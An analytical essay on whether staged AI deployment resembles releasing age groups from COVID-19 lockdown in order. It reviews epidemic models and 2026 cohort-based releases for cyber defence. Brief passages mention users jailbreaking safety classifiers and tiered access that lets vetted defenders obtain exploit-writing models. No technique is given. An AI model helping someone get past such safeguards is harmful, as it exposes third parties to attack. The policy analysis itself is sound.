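# Staged deployment of AI compared with releasing groups from lockdown in order

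## The comparison and its five premises

In staged deployment, a developer gives successive groups of users access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, starting with a few organisations and waiting some weeks or months before opening it to more people. Governments faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could lift a lockdown for everybody at once, or free part of the population and keep the rest at home longer.

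In *Staggered Release Policies for COVID-19 Control*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that releasing the young from lockdown first, then the middle-aged, then the elderly could lead to fewer deaths than releasing all three groups together, if the timing was right.

AI developers now do something that looks similar. On 28 October 2026, Google gave its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a small group of cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems from attack (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Thirteen days later, paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month got it too. Google set no date for its cheaper plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Sometimes a government helps choose who goes first. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6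 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*).

Staged deployment and ordered release from lockdown both hold everyone back, let one group go, wait, and then let the next group go. In the simulations, the order saved lives because of particular facts about how diseases spread. The finding gives a developer reason to release a model this way only to the extent that those facts have counterparts in AI.

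### Thresholds and overshoot

The simplest epidemic model sorts a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infected, and people who have recovered and can no longer catch it. With S, I and R for the three shares of the population, Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, give the usual equations:

dS/dt = −βSI,  dI/dt = βSI − γI,  dR/dt = γI

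Here β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and γ is the rate at which they recover. New infections come from contact between susceptible and infected people, so the infection term contains the product SI.

The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀ (unrelated to the R for "recovered"). It is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. As the disease spreads and more people become immune, the number of new infections per case falls to R₀ multiplied by the susceptible share. The outbreak starts to shrink once this number drops below 1. This happens when the susceptible share falls below 1/R₀, so that the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, known as the herd immunity threshold. The threshold is half the population for a disease with an R₀ of 2 and 80% for an R₀ of 5.

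Crossing the threshold does not stop the epidemic. At that moment a great many people are infected, and they go on infecting others, as Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) point out in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*. The infections that come after the threshold are the overshoot. To calculate it one needs the share of people who escape infection altogether, s∞, which solves the equation

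s∞ = e^(−R₀(1 − s∞))

The left side is the share that escapes. The right side is the chance that any one person escapes, given that a share 1 − s∞ of the population was infectious at some point, and in a large population the two must agree. The overshoot is then 1/R₀ − s∞. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in this model it can never exceed 29.8% of the population, a maximum that it reaches when R₀ is about 2.15. With a much more contagious disease, most people have already caught it before the peak and few remain to catch it afterwards. The formulas give these values:

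| R₀ | Herd immunity threshold | Total share infected | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2.15 | 53% | 83% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19% |

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the model to the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, where R₀ was about 2.3 and the disease spread largely unchecked. About 36% of the city had caught it when infections peaked and another 30% caught it afterwards, close to the overshoot that the model predicts. But for an R₀ of 2.3, the model also predicts that 57% would have caught it by the peak, so something besides immunity, perhaps people's own caution, had probably slowed the disease by then.

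A lockdown lowers β by cutting contacts, but it makes nobody immune. If most people are still susceptible when it ends, β rises again and the epidemic resumes. R₀ alone determines the threshold, but the overshoot also depends on the epidemic's path, so well-timed control measures can shrink it. To study the order of release as well, modellers have to split the population into groups, each with its own contact rate and death rate, and specify how much the groups mix.

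### How developers give, limit and end access

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, copy and run a model with open weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that when only selected customers use a hosted system, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. The developer has no such control over copies on other people's machines. The same guide recommends hosted access as a preliminary step for developers who plan to publish the weights eventually. Stability AI took that route in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI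 Release* (2023).

Developers have staged different things at different times. In 2019 OpenAI staged versions of its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *Staged release*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tentatively proposes staging features instead. A developer would at first offer the model without fine-tuning (further training by the customer) or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out long tasks), and would use this narrow release to find and fix problems. In 2026 developers have mostly staged deployment by groups of users. A cohort is the group that gets access at one stage, or the group that a government releases from lockdown at one stage.

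Early cohorts often get trusted access, which is limited to vetted users and often comes with fewer safeguards than the public version. For example, Google's Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, offers cyber defence tools to governments and trusted partners. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Cohorts can therefore differ in what they receive as well as when they receive it.

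The main safeguard on Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about, say, cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Classifiers block some harmless requests, and users sometimes find a wording that gets past them, known as a jailbreak.

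A stage gate is the condition that a developer must meet before it admits the next cohort. Anthropic had set one for its earlier Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared from April 2026 with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made general release of that level of capability conditional on safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse.

After release, a developer has two further tools. A model fix is a change to the model or its safeguards. Withdrawal, or recall, means ending access to a model already in use, and the withdrawal lag is the time between noticing a harm and stopping access. Anthropic used both tools that same June. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order on 12 June, trained a new classifier against a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according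 to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### The argument

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between lockdown release and staged deployment. The closest papers use other ideas from epidemiology. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the course of a type of AI incident into six phases, modelled on those of an infectious hazard, and matches policies to each phase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer. It lists staged release to limited user groups as a way to reduce risk. It also mentions infectious disease prevention nearby, but as an example of layered defences, where one safeguard still works if another fails. This section therefore treats the argument from lockdowns to AI as a hypothesis to test.

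The comparison requires translating a few terms. A lockdown policy releases people, and the harm it tries to limit is death from infection. Staged deployment releases a model to people, and the harm is any damage that results from their use of it, such as a break-in at a hospital that an attacker carries out with the model's help. The closest equivalent to immunity is repair, which can be a better safeguard on the model or a patch for flawed software that an attacker could exploit with or without AI. The translated argument has five premises.

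1. Groups differ in the harm that follows from releasing them. In the early COVID-19 figures that Zhao and colleagues used, the disease killed around 10% of infected people over 65, around 1% of those between 35 and 65, and under 0.1% of those younger than 35. A model that finds flaws in software is less likely to cause damage in the hands of a vetted security team than in the hands of an anonymous stranger.

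2. Releasing the first group makes later releases safer. Young people who catch the disease and recover no longer pass it on, so the elderly meet fewer infectious people when their turn comes. Early users of a model find and patch flaws in their software, or report gaps in the safeguards, before most attackers have access.

3. Whoever controls the release can keep the groups apart between stages. The elderly stay at home and have little contact with the young people among whom the disease is spreading. People outside the first cohort cannot get the same capability through a leak, a stolen account or a rival's product.

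4. An observable signal shows when to open the next stage. Health officials can wait until infections start to fall, or test people for antibodies to estimate how many are immune. A developer can track misuse, new jailbreaks and the number of known flaws that still lack a patch.

5. Nobody can cheaply undo a mistake, so caution must come before release. A second lockdown slows an outbreak, but it cures none of the people who have already caught the disease. A developer who releases a dangerous model too early cannot reverse the attacks that it has already made possible, and can stop further ones only at great cost.

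The conclusion is that releasing groups from lockdown, or giving users access to AI, in order and at set times causes less total harm than doing so for everyone on the same day.

Differences in risk suggest who should go first, but on their own they give no reason to pause between groups. If each release did a fixed amount of harm regardless of earlier releases, the total would be the same in any order. Premise 2 gives a reason to wait, because it says that the harm from a later release depends on an earlier one. Separation preserves the gain from the earlier release until the next group is released, and the developer uses the signal to decide how long to wait. Premise 5 responds to the alternative of releasing to everyone at once and correcting whatever goes wrong. The lockdown simulations did not include that alternative, because in the policies that Zhao and colleagues compared, no group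 goes back into lockdown after being released.

"Simultaneous release" could mean opening a model to everyone on the day the first cohort would have received it, or on the day the last cohort would have. Staging fairly easily does better than the early release, because it keeps the riskiest users away for longer. The late release is much harder to improve on, because nobody can misuse the model before then. If total harm is the only measure, and the benefits of earlier access count for nothing, staging can do better than the late release only if the first cohort's use prevents more harm later than it causes in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues counted only deaths, with no credit for reopening the economy sooner, and in their simulations well-timed staggered release led to fewer deaths than simultaneous release on either date.

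## Why ordered release lowers deaths in epidemic models, and when it fails

### Four release schedules in one simulation

Zhao and colleagues published their simulations first as a preprint and then, with changes, as a journal article. The bolder claims are in the preprint. Its model splits the population at ages 35 and 65 into young, middle-aged and elderly groups. Each group has seven compartments (susceptible, exposed, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, in hospital, recovered and dead), compared with three in the simplest model. Exposed people have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. This stage lasts ten days on average, and they are then infectious for about a week.

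The young have the most contacts. Among themselves they have a basic reproduction number of 5, against 3.6 for the middle-aged and 2.4 for the elderly. The groups meet through what modellers call preferential mixing. Each group i keeps a fixed share εᵢ of its contacts for its own members and spreads the rest over the whole population, so that the share of its contacts that falls on group j is

cᵢⱼ = εᵢδᵢⱼ + (1 − εᵢ)fⱼ

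Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same group and 0 otherwise, and fⱼ is group j's share of all contacts not reserved for people's own groups. The young reserve 70% of their contacts for one another, the middle-aged 50% and the elderly 90%, so the elderly in this model have little contact with other groups even before a lockdown.

In the model, a lockdown cuts a group's contacts by 76%. Release brings them back to about 90% of normal, because some precautions remain. The model also accounts for hospital strain by raising each hospital patient's risk of death as the number of patients grows.

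Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of ending a lockdown that starts for everyone on day 70 of the outbreak. In the table, the peak is the largest number of people with symptoms at any one time, and the death rates are the shares of all elderly people and of the whole population who die.

| Schedule | Young out | Middle-aged out | Elderly out | Peak per 100,000 | Elderly death rate | Overall death rate |
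|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Day 170 | Day 170 | Day 170 | 3,116 | 6.62% | 1.43% |
| Young first | Day 100 | Day 170 | Day 170 | 2,103 | 5.76% | 1.25% |
| Three stages, hasty | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 170 | 3,132 | 5.62% | 1.27% |
| Three stages, patient | Day 100 | Day 150 | Day 190 | 2,040 | 5.25% | 1.19% |

Under simultaneous release, hardly anyone has become immune by day 170, so the epidemic restarts almost from the beginning. If the young leave lockdown on day 100 instead, a wave of infection passes through the people it is least likely to kill, and many of them have recovered by the time the older groups leave.

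Under the hasty schedule, the middle-aged came out while the wave among the young was still growing and only about 17% of the population was immune. Adding a second large group, nearly all of it susceptible, pushed the peak slightly above that of simultaneous release. The extra immunity helped the elderly a little, but the disease kills the middle-aged far more often than the young, and the additional middle-aged deaths outweighed that benefit. Overall deaths were therefore higher than if only the young had come out early. Under the patient schedule, infections had begun to fall and about 34% of the population was immune by the time the middle-aged came out, and their release caused only a small rise in infections.

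The patient schedule has the lowest overall death rate of the four, but it both frees the middle-aged later than the hasty one and keeps the elderly at home for 20 more days. Some of the fall from 1.27% to 1.19% may come from those 20 days. Separating the two effects would require a schedule that frees the middle-aged on day 150 and the elderly on day 170, which is not among the four.

Some of the preprint's dates are also inconsistent. The durations that Zhao and colleagues list put the hasty release of the middle-aged on day 130, as in the table above, but a caption puts it on day 140. They also count 110 days of lockdown before simultaneous release, but the listed dates give 100. Infections among the young peak at about day 142, so the hasty release comes either about twelve days or about two days before the peak, and the explanation still holds in both cases.

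A larger problem is that the simulations can't establish the abstract's claim that the optimal policy "must be sequential in nature". They show only that some ordered schedules beat two simultaneous releases, an early one on day 100 and the late one on day 170. No schedule relaxes the rules halfway for everyone, since the middle-aged and the elderly are always either in full lockdown or almost free, and only the young are ever under partial restrictions.

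The journal article, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "an illustrative paper, not a prescriptive one", no longer includes the claim. In it, they regrouped the population so that people of any age at high medical risk stay home with the elderly. They also removed the term for hospital strain and let the young resume only part of their normal contacts. Freeing the young 20 to 50 days into a 120-day lockdown still cut deaths, both among the most vulnerable and overall, by 7% to 28% compared with simultaneous release. Timing mattered here too, since in their example freeing the second group on day 60 helped the most vulnerable slightly but led to more deaths overall than keeping that group home until the end.

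### Where the saved lives come from

Rampini (2020), in *Sequential Lifting of COVID-19 Interventions with Population Heterogeneity*, uses a simpler model that makes it easier to see why the order helps. The model splits the population at age 55, with 71% in the younger group. The disease kills 0.06% of infected people in the younger group and 2.67% in the older group. Without a lockdown, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and the basic reproduction number is 2.4. A lockdown in week 11 cuts all contacts by 75%. Under ordered release, contacts within the younger group return to normal in week 16, while contacts within the older group and between the two groups stay at a quarter of their usual level until week 45.

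| | Everyone out in week 16 | Younger in week 16, older in week 45 | Everyone out in week 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, share of population | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.73% |
| Younger people who never catch it | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Older people who never catch it | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Peak need for hospital beds, share of population | 0.86% | 0.22% | 0.83% |

In this model, keeping everyone at home for another 29 weeks saves almost nobody and only delays the epidemic, but releasing groups in order cuts deaths by 38%.

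Ordered release lowers deaths partly by reducing the overshoot, the share of the population infected beyond the herd immunity threshold. With a basic reproduction number of 2.4, that threshold is 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%. The equation for s∞ given earlier has the solution 0.12, so an unchecked epidemic infects about 88% of the population. Rampini's simulation gives a slightly higher figure of 90%, probably because it advances a week at a time. Under ordered release the total is 73%, so the overshoot shrinks from about 32% of the population to about 15%. This happens because the epidemic arrives as two smaller waves, and fewer people are infectious when the population crosses the threshold.

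The rest of the fall in deaths comes from a shift of infections from older to younger people. As a rough estimate from Rampini's numbers, if total infections had fallen from 90% to 73% equally in both groups, deaths would have dropped from 0.74% of the population to about 0.60%. The shift accounts for the remaining drop to 0.46%, so fewer infections overall and the shift each explain about half of the fall in deaths. If the shift is calculated first, its share rises to about three-fifths.

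A lower hospital peak can also save lives, but these figures don't include that benefit, because Rampini's death rates stay the same however full the hospitals are. Under simultaneous release in week 16, demand for hospital beds peaks at about three times the number the United States had. Under ordered release it stays within that number, although the need for intensive care is still more than double the capacity. In a real epidemic, some patients would survive because of the lower peak, and the hospital term in Zhao and colleagues' preprint is an attempt to count them. The journal article found a benefit without that term, so the case for ordered release does not depend on hospital strain.

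The benefit of releasing younger people first depends on older people being unable to sustain an epidemic among themselves, a condition that COVID-19 generally meets but other diseases need not. In *Modeling strict age-targeted mitigation strategies for COVID-19*, Chikina and Pegden (2020) used survey-based estimates of how often Americans of different ages meet to calculate how well the disease would spread if only people above a certain age, or only people below it, could catch it. With a basic reproduction number between 2 and 3, the older group generally could not sustain an epidemic by itself, but the younger group could, even if every older person were immune. Yet the share of infected people who die rises from 0.006% among teenagers to 9.3% among people over 80. The people who do most to spread the disease are thus the least likely to die of it, and their immunity protects the others.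 Chikina and Pegden point out that if older people could keep an epidemic going among themselves, holding them back would achieve little, because they would catch the disease after their release anyway.

### Comparing the best ordered release with the best uniform policy

Rampini and Zhao et al. both compared ordered release with a strict lockdown that ends almost completely on one day. Such a lockdown is easy to improve on because it builds up almost no immunity and then lets the epidemic run at nearly full speed, producing close to the largest possible overshoot. A milder restriction on everybody, kept up for long enough, would let total infections approach the herd immunity threshold slowly and stop not far beyond it.

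On Rampini's figures, 0.48% of the population would die if the epidemic stopped exactly at the 58% threshold, with infections spread evenly over both groups. That is only slightly more than the 0.46% under ordered release, even though neither group is released first. No government could control an epidemic so precisely, so 0.48% is a limit, not a forecast. But Rampini did not optimise the timing of the ordered schedule either.

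Chikina and Pegden did include milder uniform policies in their model. The best of these reduces transmission by 40% for all ages and cuts deaths by nearly half compared with doing nothing. For every basic reproduction number they tried, some policy that treated age groups differently did better than the best uniform policy. Other policies that treated age groups differently did worse, "sometimes much worse".

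Keeling, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK*, fitted a more detailed model to British hospital data from the spring of 2020. They projected 198,000 deaths by the end of 2021 if the whole population stayed in lockdown until the end of 2020 and then came out together. They projected 138,000 if only people over 60 stayed in lockdown until then and everyone else came out in May. A halfway relaxation for all ages, followed by full release at the end of 2020, gave about 152,000, which is roughly three-quarters of the same reduction without treating age groups differently. The ranges for the full lockdown (131,000 to 234,000) and the lockdown of over-60s (111,000 to 165,000) overlap, and the difference between 152,000 and 138,000 is well within them.

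*Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) provides the most systematic comparison of targeted and uniform lockdowns. In its targeted plans, a planner chooses how severe the lockdown is for each age group at each moment. Keeping deaths below 0.1% of the adult population cost 25.9% of a year's economic output under the best uniform plan, which treats everyone alike, and about 17.6% under the best targeted plan.

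The best plan keeps the young under a partial lockdown too, because older people who are supposed to stay at home still meet them. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that almost all of the gain comes from treating the oldest group differently, and that a separate rule for the middle-aged adds little. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results, in which releasing the young first achieves most of the gain and a third stage either improves the outcome modestly or worsens it, depending on the date.

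Some of the benefit might also appear without any policy. Rampini acknowledges that older people have good reason to stay at home when infections rise. A model in which people never change their behaviour on their own will then exaggerate the effect of the official order of release.

### Leaks between groups, fading immunity and vaccines

The older group benefits only if it avoids most of the infections among the young. Rampini tested this by letting contacts between the two groups recover to half their normal level, instead of a quarter, during the first stage. Deaths rose from 0.46% to 0.50% of the population, and the share of older people who escaped infection fell from 45% to 40%. Zhao and colleagues reported that ordered release kept its advantage even when they removed the groups' preference for mixing with their own members. On this evidence, the groups need only be partly separated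 for ordered release to lower deaths.

In two other models, age-targeted restrictions worked well only when they were strict. Chikina and Pegden assumed a 70% cut in transmission for everyone still under restrictions. When they tried moderate restrictions instead, the age-targeted policies did poorly. Abernethy and Glass (2022), in *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland*, simulated a single lockdown of up to 100 days, either for all ages or only for people over 60. The lockdown for over-60s produced the fewest deaths, but only if it was about as strict and as long as the model allowed. With weaker or shorter restrictions, it did worse than an equivalent lockdown of the whole population. Restricting only people over 80, or only those between 60 and 80, was also worse than restricting everyone.

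One likely reason for the difference is how long the older group stays at home. In Rampini's model, it stays there for 29 weeks after the younger group comes out, about twice as long as the longest lockdown in the Northern Irish model. If the older group comes out while the wave among the young is still large, it catches the disease anyway, despite having spent months at home.

Some of the older group in Rampini's model would catch the disease even if no infection crossed between the groups during the first stage. The younger group is 71% of the population, so the reproduction number among its members alone would be 0.71 × 2.4, or about 1.7. The equation for s∞ then gives a wave that infects 69% of them, or 49% of the whole population, which is short of the 58% needed for herd immunity. Infections would rise again once the older group was released, and about a third of its members would catch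 the disease, compared with 55% in Rampini's simulation. This illustrates a difficulty that Chikina and Pegden also found. If the first group released is too small, a second wave follows when everyone else is released, but if it is too large, the first wave fills the intensive care units.

Households make it harder to choose the age limit for release. A 30-year-old who lives with a grandparent cannot go back to normal life without risking bringing the infection home. Chikina and Pegden therefore ran each of their policies a second time with only two-thirds of the younger people released, and found that the best age limit depends on that fraction. A government would have to guess the fraction in advance or adjust the policy as it learned more.

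All of these calculations also assume that people who recover stay immune until the epidemic is over. Acemoglu and colleagues note that they had no conclusive evidence for this. If immunity fades, waiting has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the protection that the young have built up wears off while the older group is still at home. For example, if immunity lasted a year on average and people lost it at a constant rate, 43% of those who recovered just after the younger group's release in Rampini's schedule would be susceptible again by the time the older group came out. Protection would keep fading after that, so the disease would keep coming back, and older people would face it sooner or later. Fading immunity alone does not reverse the ranking of the schedules, but it means that a long enough wait is no longer sure to make the last release safe.

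A vaccine changes the problem more deeply, because it makes people immune without making them ill. The case for ordered release rests on the assumption that most of the population will have to catch the disease. If so, it is better for the young to catch it first. But if a vaccine is coming soon, it is better still for as few people as possible to catch the disease before it arrives. Rampini calls this the most important limitation of the analysis, and Chikina and Pegden say that containing the epidemic indefinitely, where that is possible, would save more lives than any of their policies.

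Abernethy and Glass simulated epidemics with and without a vaccine. Without one, locking down at the first sign of trouble was a poor long-term strategy because it only delayed deaths, which stayed low while lockdowns remained available and then caught up. With a vaccine on the way, the same quick reaction was the best policy because the delay saved lives. After a single strict lockdown, vaccination reduced total deaths from 10,000–12,000 to 5,000–6,000.

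Rampini replies that ordered release keeps older people at home for longer than releasing everyone early would, which raises the chance that a treatment or vaccine arrives before they are exposed. This helps a government that does not know when a vaccine will come. It is a good argument against releasing everyone early, but a weak one against keeping infections low in all groups until a vaccine arrives, because a large wave among the young reaches some older people through their remaining contacts.

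Reaching immunity through infection also takes a long time if hospitals are to cope. De Vlas and Coffeng (2021), in *Achieving herd immunity against COVID-19 at the country level*, proposed releasing a country region by region, with vulnerable people staying at home until their region was immune. They estimated that people would have to live under strict control for about 14 months on average. In the UK, vaccination began about nine months after the first lockdown. The country reopened in steps in 2021, easing the rules for all ages together.

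### The dispute over focused protection

The question became a public dispute in October 2020, before anyone knew how well the vaccines would work. Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya, professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, published an open letter called the Great Barrington Declaration. They recommended "focused protection", in which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection, while governments did much more to protect the old and the frail. For example, nursing homes could employ staff who had already recovered from infection and often test other staff and visitors, and retired people could have their groceries delivered. The professors' main reason was the harm lockdowns do, such as missed cancer screening, missed childhood vaccinations and worse mental health.

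Another group of researchers responded later that month in the medical journal *The Lancet* with a letter known as the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that an epidemic among the young would spread to the rest of the population, and that nobody had shown that infection gives lasting immunity. They also thought it impractical and unethical to isolate the vulnerable, who make up as much as 30% of the population in some regions. They proposed suppressing the virus until vaccines arrived.

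The models partly support both sides. The Declaration was right that fewer people die when the young catch the disease first, if most people are going to catch it anyway. The Memorandum's objections match the conditions that weaken or remove this benefit in the models: leaks between groups, fading immunity and an approaching vaccine. Vaccination began in the UK about two months after the Declaration, so waiting was the better choice in hindsight. Supporters of focused protection can answer that nobody could count on this in early October, and that a strategy of waiting has no natural end if the vaccine fails. Critics can answer that a government that suppressed the virus in vain could still switch to focused protection after a longer lockdown, whereas one that let the virus spread could not undo the infections.

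The remaining question was whether a government can keep the virus away from vulnerable people in practice. The UK had already tried. From March 2020 it advised people at very high medical risk to "shield" by staying at home and keeping their distance even from those they lived with, and it supported them with food parcels and medicine deliveries.

Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable*, used linked health records to study the policy's first year in Wales. The study, called EVITE Immunity, covered about 117,000 people who were shielding, according to Social Care Today's *Covid 19 shielding did not help the vulnerable study shows* (2023). More than a third had a severe respiratory condition, and others had cancer or took medicines that suppress the immune system. They died more often and needed more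 health care than the general population, as one would expect of people who were already ill. Snooks and colleagues also found no clear effect on infections, which is more telling because the policy's whole purpose was to prevent them.

This is weaker evidence against shielding than it may seem. The two populations differed in wealth, health before the pandemic, and how often people took a test. If vulnerable people tested more often, the records would contain more of their infections. They also had more reason to visit hospitals, where they could catch the disease. Their infection rate might have been much higher without shielding. Comparing shielded people with similarly vulnerable people who had not been advised to shield would give better evidence. Medical Xpress' *New study* (2023) reported that the researchers were still working on such a comparison when they published.

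Figures from England have a similar weakness. By the end of August 2020, the clinically extremely vulnerable, the people advised to shield, made up 4% of the population and accounted for 19% of all deaths, according to the Health Foundation's *Research reveals devastating and lasting impact of the pandemic*. But seriously ill people are more likely to die in any year, and some of those who died in the spring had caught the virus before the advice could help them.

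Supporters of focused protection can also fairly object that shielding was not what they had proposed, since it consisted mostly of advice and deliveries and left much of the risk in care homes and hospitals unaddressed. But for much of the Welsh study's first year, restrictions on the rest of the population also kept infections down outside the homes of people who were shielding. Under focused protection, the young would have gone back to normal life and infections among them would have been far more common, so the measures protecting the vulnerable would have had to block many more potential exposures.

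## Who should get access first

The argument from lockdowns assumes that releasing some groups does more harm than releasing others. This also holds for AI users, but the harm falls on different people. A 25-year-old who left lockdown early took on some of the risk personally, and modellers could rank groups largely by how often the disease killed their members. When someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients and staff suffer, and the user may lose nothing. A user's own vulnerability is therefore a poor guide to how early they should get the model.

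A better guide combines trustworthiness with defensive value. Early access can cause damage if a group's members misuse the model or thieves steal their accounts, but the group can also use the model to prevent later damage. Giving a group early access lowers total harm only if the group prevents more damage than the developer expects its access to cause. The groups for which this difference is largest should go first.

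A school district, for example, is trustworthy, but it can't repair the software it buys, so giving it early access prevents little harm. A freelance security researcher may prevent a lot of harm, but a developer who knows only the researcher's email address can hardly estimate M. The maker of a widely used operating system does well on both counts. D also depends on who else is in the cohort. Two companies that scan the same software library will find many of the same flaws, so a developer should choose members who look after different code.

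Governments had an easier task in the pandemic, because releasing the young first was both low-risk and protective. With AI, these two criteria can conflict. A large software company can repair more than anyone else, but it also has thousands of employees whose accounts a thief could steal. Governments could also check age from birth records, whereas an AI developer has to identify attackers posing as defenders.

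### Cybersecurity, biology and companion chatbots

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers want nearly the same capability. A defender must find a flaw to repair it, and often needs an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) to check that the repair works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example with three levels of access. When a user asked for an exploit for a publicly known flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refused or offered something harmless, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for doing that and tried it on a test server. The developer can't confirm from such a request alone that the user has permission to attack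 the website, so it has to judge the user too.

Policy researchers call favouring defenders in this way differential access, and in 2025 they distinguished three approaches to it. For low-risk capabilities, a developer can *promote access* by opening the model to everyone and helping important defenders adopt it. For riskier capabilities, it can *manage access* by checking who users are, giving more access to those with a good reason, and monitoring what they do. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can *deny by default* and admit only a few defenders under strict security. The choice depends on the model and on the defender, particularly how securely the defender can handle the model and how many other people rely on the defender's work.

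Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. If a developer denied access to all of them, attackers might still steal the model or build a similar one, and nobody would have prepared. Defenders who can't handle a dangerous model safely may not need direct access to it. Under one proposed scheme, the model's operator would stage mock attacks on other organisations' systems and tell those organisations what weaknesses it found.

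Biology offers much less reason to choose an early group. A laboratory that learns how someone could make a virus more dangerous can't send out a fix the way a software company can patch a flaw over the internet. Even COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took about eleven months to get from the publication of the virus's genome to the first vaccinations in the UK. A gap of a few weeks between cohorts would therefore achieve little.

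A few early users could still build defences, such as vaccine developers, public health laboratories, and companies that make DNA to order and screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Most biologists would use the model for ordinary research, which is valuable but does not make later misuse less harmful. D is therefore close to zero for nearly every group, while M could be enormous.

Developers have mostly blocked dangerous biology requests for the public, with no date for lifting the block. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that can pause a suspicious answer about biology or cybersecurity while a larger model reviews the conversation. A developer could exempt vetted biologists, but this would be a lasting difference in access rather than the first stage of a release to everybody, because their use would not make that release any safer.

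With companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, the person most at risk is usually the user. The chatbot might encourage self-harm, for instance, or take the place of human company. The epidemic rule of releasing the least vulnerable first therefore applies directly. Adults should get access before minors, although in the pandemic the same rule put the young first.

Chatbot companies mostly did the reverse, letting teenagers in early and restricting them later. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with them from 25 November, and would limit minors to two hours a day until then. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. That month OpenAI began to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from their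 behaviour and apply stricter rules to accounts that seemed to belong to minors.

The order of release applies to chatbots better than the reason for waiting does. Adults who use a chatbot don't develop an immunity that protects teenagers. Teenagers benefit only from what the company learns and corrects, and adults may never run into the problems that matter most to a 13-year-old. Age is also a rough measure of vulnerability, since an isolated or mentally ill adult may be in more danger than most teenagers.

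### How developers chose their first users in 2026

Cybersecurity gives the best case for an early cohort, and most of the staged deployments of 2026 were about it.

| Start | Release | Early users | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | 12 named launch partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic selected them |
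| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber, through Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | They applied, and OpenAI checked them |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview, second cohort | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Anthropic selected them |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol preview | About 20 organisations | The US government approved each one |

Anthropic chose its first cohort largely by how many people depend on each member's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The company wanted to move quickly because it expected others to catch up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, estimated the lead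 at six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

Anthropic stated a more precise criterion for the second cohort, which was that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Many came from industries the first cohort had hardly covered, such as power, water, health care and communications. This fits the rule above, because another operating system maker would have added less than the first water or power company.

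OpenAI instead based access on identity. It piloted Trusted Access for Cyber in February and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software can increasingly apply. By May OpenAI offered the three levels of access described above and recommended the middle one for most defenders. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into giving away a password.

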